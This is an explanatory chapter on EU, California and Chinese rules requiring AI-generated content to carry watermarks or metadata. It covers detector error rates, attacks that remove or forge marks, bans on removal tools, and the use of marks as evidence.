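Marking AI outputs was largely voluntary in Europe and the United States until August 2026. The European Union and California now require it from companies that offer generative AI there, which should increase the share of AI content that is marked. The laws do much less about people who remove marks or run a model that never adds them, and neither law sets a maximum error rate for detectors.

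### Article 50(2)

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the EU market, to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to make sure people can detect the marks. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

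Enforcement has barely begun. Poland's AI office, the EU's first national enforcement body of its kind, started work on 28 October, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). European bodies were still writing the common technical standards on the day the grace period ended.

In July the European Commission (2026) published guidelines on Article 50. They define robustness to include resistance to deliberate attacks as well as ordinary changes, so a mark that survives only compression does not comply. Neither does a mark without an available detector. Feasibility does not depend on a provider's own resources, so a small company cannot cite a lack of money or staff. But providers do not have to use experimental methods, which probably include the pseudorandom codes described earlier. Those codes have strong proofs but work poorly on text.

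The guidelines also exempt source code, single words, image captions and messages that only machines read. Providers don't have to mark text after correcting its grammar or translating it, but they must mark summaries and rewrites that change the style or meaning. Most of these exemptions cover content that is hard to watermark, since code, captions and corrected essays leave little room for a mark. Translations can carry a full mark, but the Commission exempts them as minor alterations of what a person wrote.

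Article 50(4) separately requires professional users of AI to label deepfakes visibly. Google has let users switch off its visible labels since August 2026. Article 50(2) allows this because it requires only the machine-readable mark. A business that publishes a deepfake must still disclose that it is one.

### The Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code published on 10 June 2026. To inform the drafting, the European Commission ordered studies of marking and detection in text, in audio, and in images and video, which it released in May as *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026). Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues concluded in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that no single technique yet meets all four legal requirements for most content that people can share online.

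Signatories must use two layers, signed metadata and a watermark, for images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs. They may add fingerprinting or logging, but neither is enough alone. One layer is enough for a closed product, such as a car's navigation system, if its output cannot leave the device.

Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Bontcheva and colleagues chose this limit because current methods lack even basic reliability on shorter text, and they expect the limit to fall. In the green-list example, a typical 200-token passage scored 8.4. A 280-character post is about 60 tokens and would average about 4.6, so a detector with a threshold of 4 would miss many such posts. The limit is technically reasonable, but it excludes most social media posts, product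 reviews and scam messages.

Signatories must also offer a free detector for each of their marks, and it must be open to the public if the public may see the content. Where feasible, the detector must show whether its result is based on metadata or a watermark. For free-form text, a company may restrict the watermark detector to verified experts, including regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, because a weak result could mislead other people. Anthropic's private preview of Claude's text detector is open to much the same groups. Companies are supposed to lift the restriction once detection is reliable enough, but the Code sets no date.

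Companies may replace a detector only with one that works at least as well and still reads the old marks. If a company closes, it must hand its detector to the authorities. This requirement is sensible because a watermark may stay in circulation long after the business that added it is gone, which was often a problem with older marks.

As of 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories of the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list did not include xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI, Moonshot AI or Amazon. In Raschka's comparison, the Chinese company Moonshot AI makes the best open-weight language model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Amazon makes the best American one, Ergo. Companies that have not signed must still obey Article 50(2). The European Commission requires them to prove that their own measures are adequate, and each national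 authority judges this for itself.

### One detector or a hundred

A reader who finds a suspicious picture does not know which company's detector to try. The Code requires signatories to solve this problem by 2 February 2027 and offers several options. Companies can adopt a common access method, so that one tool can send a file to many detectors. They can build a shared detector. Or they can add a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that identifies the right detector for software to use.

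Sending every file to every detector multiplies the false positives. If a tool queries 100 independent detectors, and each wrongly flags about 1 in 1,000 unmarked pictures, the chance that at least one flags a given unmarked picture is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent. To bring the combined rate back to 1 in 1,000, each detector would need a rate of about 1 in 100,000. There should be fewer detectors in practice, because many signatories build on another company's model and can use its mark. But a tool that queries many detectors still needs much stricter thresholds than a company needs for its own detector, and stricter thresholds miss more damaged marks.

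A signpost avoids most of these extra tests. It also lets attackers identify the scheme they face, something Bulychev and colleagues had to train a classifier to do. If an attacker erases the signpost, the watermark remains, but the reader has to go back to trying every detector. The Code requires safeguards against such misuse without specifying them.

### Tests without a pass mark

Bontcheva and colleagues require "low error rates" but set no numbers, so one company could count 1 false positive in 100 as low while another aims for 1 in a million.

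A fixed rate in the Code would soon be out of date, and one that is easy to achieve for a large picture may be impossible for 200 tokens of factual text. The Code could still have required every company to publish its error rates at a stated threshold, which would have let outsiders compare them. Instead, companies test their marks against their own benchmarks until the authorities recognise common ones. Regulators can ask for the documentation, but must keep trade secrets in it confidential.

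Under the Code, the layers are also assessed together. Suppose that 40 per cent of shared pictures keep their signed metadata and 80 per cent keep a readable watermark. If these losses are independent, at least one layer survives in 1 − 0.6 × 0.2, or 88 per cent, of cases. This figure is a fair measure of what a reader will find on average, but it is of little use for screenshots, which always lose the metadata and so depend entirely on the watermark. A regulator would need to see the screenshot results separately.

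If a detector reports AI whenever it finds either of two layers, the second layer also makes removal harder but forgery easier. An attacker must remove both layers to hide a picture's origin, while a forger has to fake only one. If success on one layer is independent of success on the other, an attacker with a 50 per cent chance of removing each layer removes both 25 per cent of the time, and a forger with a 20 per cent chance of faking each fakes at least one 36 per cent of the time. The combined score can therefore look good on removal even though forgery has become easier.

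### Old failures and new rules

The drafters clearly knew the older research, because their list of tests includes rotation, cropping, printing and scanning, filming a screen, and playing a sound aloud and re-recording it. The table compares the Code's requirements with failures covered in earlier sections.

| Known failure | What signatories must do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots lose signed metadata | Add a watermark as well | Free-form text has no second layer |
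| Stretching or cropping misaligns the mark | Test against such changes | How many marks must survive |
| Regeneration or paraphrasing removes the mark | Test against both | How many marks must survive |
| Attackers copy a mark to other content | Test against copying | Edits that change the meaning and leave the mark intact |
| Queries to a detector reveal its weaknesses | Protect access where exposure would endanger the mark | Detectors that run on a user's own computer |
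| Some models add no mark | Mark the output of their own systems | Models that people run and modify themselves |

Alongside compression, the Code lists paraphrasing and repeated translation as typical processing, which makes the test demanding because either of these two can easily remove a text watermark. A company can meet this test only because the Code requires robustness, like the other qualities, as far as is technically feasible. In effect, companies must measure this weakness but do not have to fix it.

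It treats forgery more narrowly. Companies must test whether their systems can detect tampering with a mark that is meant to misrepresent where content came from. A company could pass this test and still be vulnerable to piggyback attacks, which change the facts in a marked text but leave the mark detectable.

The rules on detectors have conflicting aims. The Commission would prefer detectors that run on people's own devices, which protects privacy and frees readers from depending on the provider, but also gives attackers unlimited private queries. The Code permits online services instead and encourages limits on the number of requests, but forbids such limits for journalists, researchers and the other expert groups. Signatories must also delete each uploaded file immediately after checking it. They may keep minimal data to prevent abuse, and will need some to recognise thousands of nearly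 identical uploads.

For open models, the Code mostly makes recommendations. It encourages developers to build watermarks into the model so that companies that build on it inherit them. Signatories' terms of use must forbid removing metadata, but a developer that releases a model under an open-source licence only has to mention keeping the metadata as good practice. The Code has practically no effect on a person who runs an unmarked copy at home.

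None of the four requirements covers how marking affects the model's behaviour, so a company could follow every measure without checking for the changes in refusals that Lasso Security reported. The European Commission could add such a test when it reviews the Code, which it will do at least every two years, according to its Q&A page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

### California and China

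California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, and the state rewrote it with SB 1000, which passed on 30 September and applied immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the original act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 covers any generative system that the public can use in California, with a temporary exemption for assistive technology. It also drops the duty to offer users a visible label.

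The law requires the hidden mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", according to the text published by CalMatters (2026). The record contains no evidence that any current mark meets this standard against a capable attacker, and signed metadata certainly does not. But the whole duty applies only where technically feasible, so the strict wording may change little in practice. The mark must also follow widely recognised industry standards, which exist for signed metadata but hardly yet for watermarks, so a company may find that watermarks, the more durable technique, have no standard to follow.

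The act covers images, video and audio but not text. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the EU Code's provider section called the two sets of rules aligned, which is broadly right for images, video and audio. The rules differ on text and on how much a mark should reveal. California requires the provider's name, the system's version, the date and time, and a unique identifier for each item, either in the mark or through a link. The EU makes such details optional, and the Commission's guidelines state that marking concerns how content was made, not who made it. A provider that kept records could use a unique identifier to find the customer, even if the identifier named no one. People who need anonymity would then face the same risk that printer dots pose.

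TechInformed reports that California's plan will also impose duties on large online platforms and sites that host AI models from 1 January 2027, and on makers of cameras and recorders from 1 January 2028. Platforms will have to read origin records that follow recognised standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). This addresses a gap, since platforms in Indicator's tests often failed to recognise marks that were there. The EU Code only encourages platforms to preserve marks.

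China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. A provider may omit the visible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. Platforms have to check uploads for the hidden label, but taking a screenshot removes it. China thus relies more on visible labels and on platforms than the EU does.

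### The dispute over compulsory marking

Supporters of these rules mostly have ordinary users in mind. Someone who shares an AI picture as a joke, or forgets to say where it came from, is not trying to hide anything, and a compulsory mark lets a platform supply the missing information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Politico report in which Ashley Casovan of the privacy association IAPP describes the change as a move from educated guesses to verified symbols. Supporters add that deceivers will have to spend time removing marks or finding other tools, and that some will make mistakes.

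Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) expect people who want to deceive to remove the marks easily or avoid them, while everyone else learns to trust whatever has no label. SB 1000's author, Senator Josh Becker, partly shares this worry. In the committee's analysis, he warned that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic, and acknowledged that some marking methods cannot yet withstand spoofing, added noise or even file compression.

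The two sides disagree more about whom the rules are for than about the technology. The evidence on removal supports the critics when a deceiver is careful. It does not show that most users will try to remove watermarks, and the laws can increase how much of the other users' AI output is marked. In the earlier example of a website, raising the marked share of AI items to 90 per cent halved the chance that an unmarked item was AI-made. Whether this makes readers better informed depends on how they interpret the remaining unmarked items. The rules do little about that, and the EU Code only encourages companies to teach people what a detector's result means.

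Marking may also discourage some honest users. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge pointed Politico to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know that AI made it. This gives an advertiser whose pictures carry a label a commercial reason to prefer a tool that doesn't mark its output. Compulsory marking reduces this incentive only if authorities also enforce it against small and foreign providers.

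A narrower dispute is whether marking text lowers its quality. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, told Euractiv that quality suffers only in very short texts, which the 200-token limit excludes. Google's large test of user ratings supports this for everyday answers, though it could not rule out rare changes in a model's decisions.

Google and Meta signed with reservations. PPC Land (2026) reported that Google criticised parts of the regime in the statement announcing its signature. A later PPC Land article described half of Meta's statement as a warning about the regime.

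### Bans on removal tools

The Code forbids signatories from marketing or promoting tools whose purpose is to circumvent machine-readable marks. It binds only signatories, so it does not stop the websites that began offering to clean Claude's text in August 2026. China's measures go further and forbid anyone from maliciously removing or forging labels, or from supplying tools for doing so.

A ban could still affect some casual users, who are more likely to try a website than to write their own software. It would hardly affect the most capable tools, such as image generators and paraphrasing programs, because they have many legitimate uses. A law that prohibited every tool able to remove a watermark would prohibit much of generative AI.

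A ban on breaking watermarks could also deter the people who find their faults. Nearly everything known about the weaknesses of watermarks comes from researchers who broke them, and HiddenLayer's attack on Amazon's Titan watermark led Amazon to repair its service. Such a law can delay publication even when no court applies it, as happened when the recording industry threatened to sue Felten's team under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act. That act would fit AI watermarks poorly because its main ban concerns technology that controls access to copyrighted works, and a provenance mark does not stop anyone from opening or copying a file.

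The EU Code exempts research and security audits from its rules on changing metadata, but its sentence on circumvention tools has no such exemption. A signatory can clearly attack its own marks in private, and the Code encourages it to hire outside experts to do so. It is less clear whether a signatory's research laboratory may release working attack software so that others can repeat its tests. This matters more while companies write their own benchmarks, because independent attacks are then the main check on their results. The ban would keep most of its benefit if it covered only tools sold or advertised for deception and explicitly exempted the publication of research.

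### Marks as evidence

A school that finds Claude's mark in an essay learns that Claude was probably involved, but the school's rules usually concern how Claude was used. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 students had Claude write their essays, and another 50 wrote their own and used Claude to translate them, which the school allows. A detector that finds 90 per cent of the marks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other essays would flag about 136 students. About one of them would be a false positive and 45 would have used Claude only to translate, so a third of the flagged students would be innocent even though nearly every flag correctly detected a mark.

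A stricter threshold would not help these students, because their essays do contain the mark. A teacher would instead have to look at drafts or ask the student to explain the essay. The mark can be a reason to start that conversation, though students who used an unmarked model would never be asked on that basis.

Courts have better means of investigation but also need more certainty. The EU Code requires detectors to provide, on request, a digitally signed result that includes a hash of the file and the time of the test. This would let a court confirm what the detector reported and which file it examined. To judge whether the result was correct, the court would also need the false positive rate for similar content and some evidence of how hard the mark is to forge.

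The accused would need a way to challenge that evidence. With most watermarks, only the company that holds the key can run a full analysis, and it may not want to reveal how its detector works. If the dispute is over whether the company's model produced something harmful, the company also has a stake in the result. An independent expert could examine the detector under a confidentiality order and test it on files whose origin is known, including forged ones. Without such a test, a court should give the mark much less weight than a signed record whose signature anyone can check, though even that record proves only who signed it.

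If Caridi had denied passing on his tapes, the film studios would likewise have needed to show that nobody else could have taken the tapes or copied his mark. An AI mark is usually weaker evidence against any one person, because it identifies only the model.
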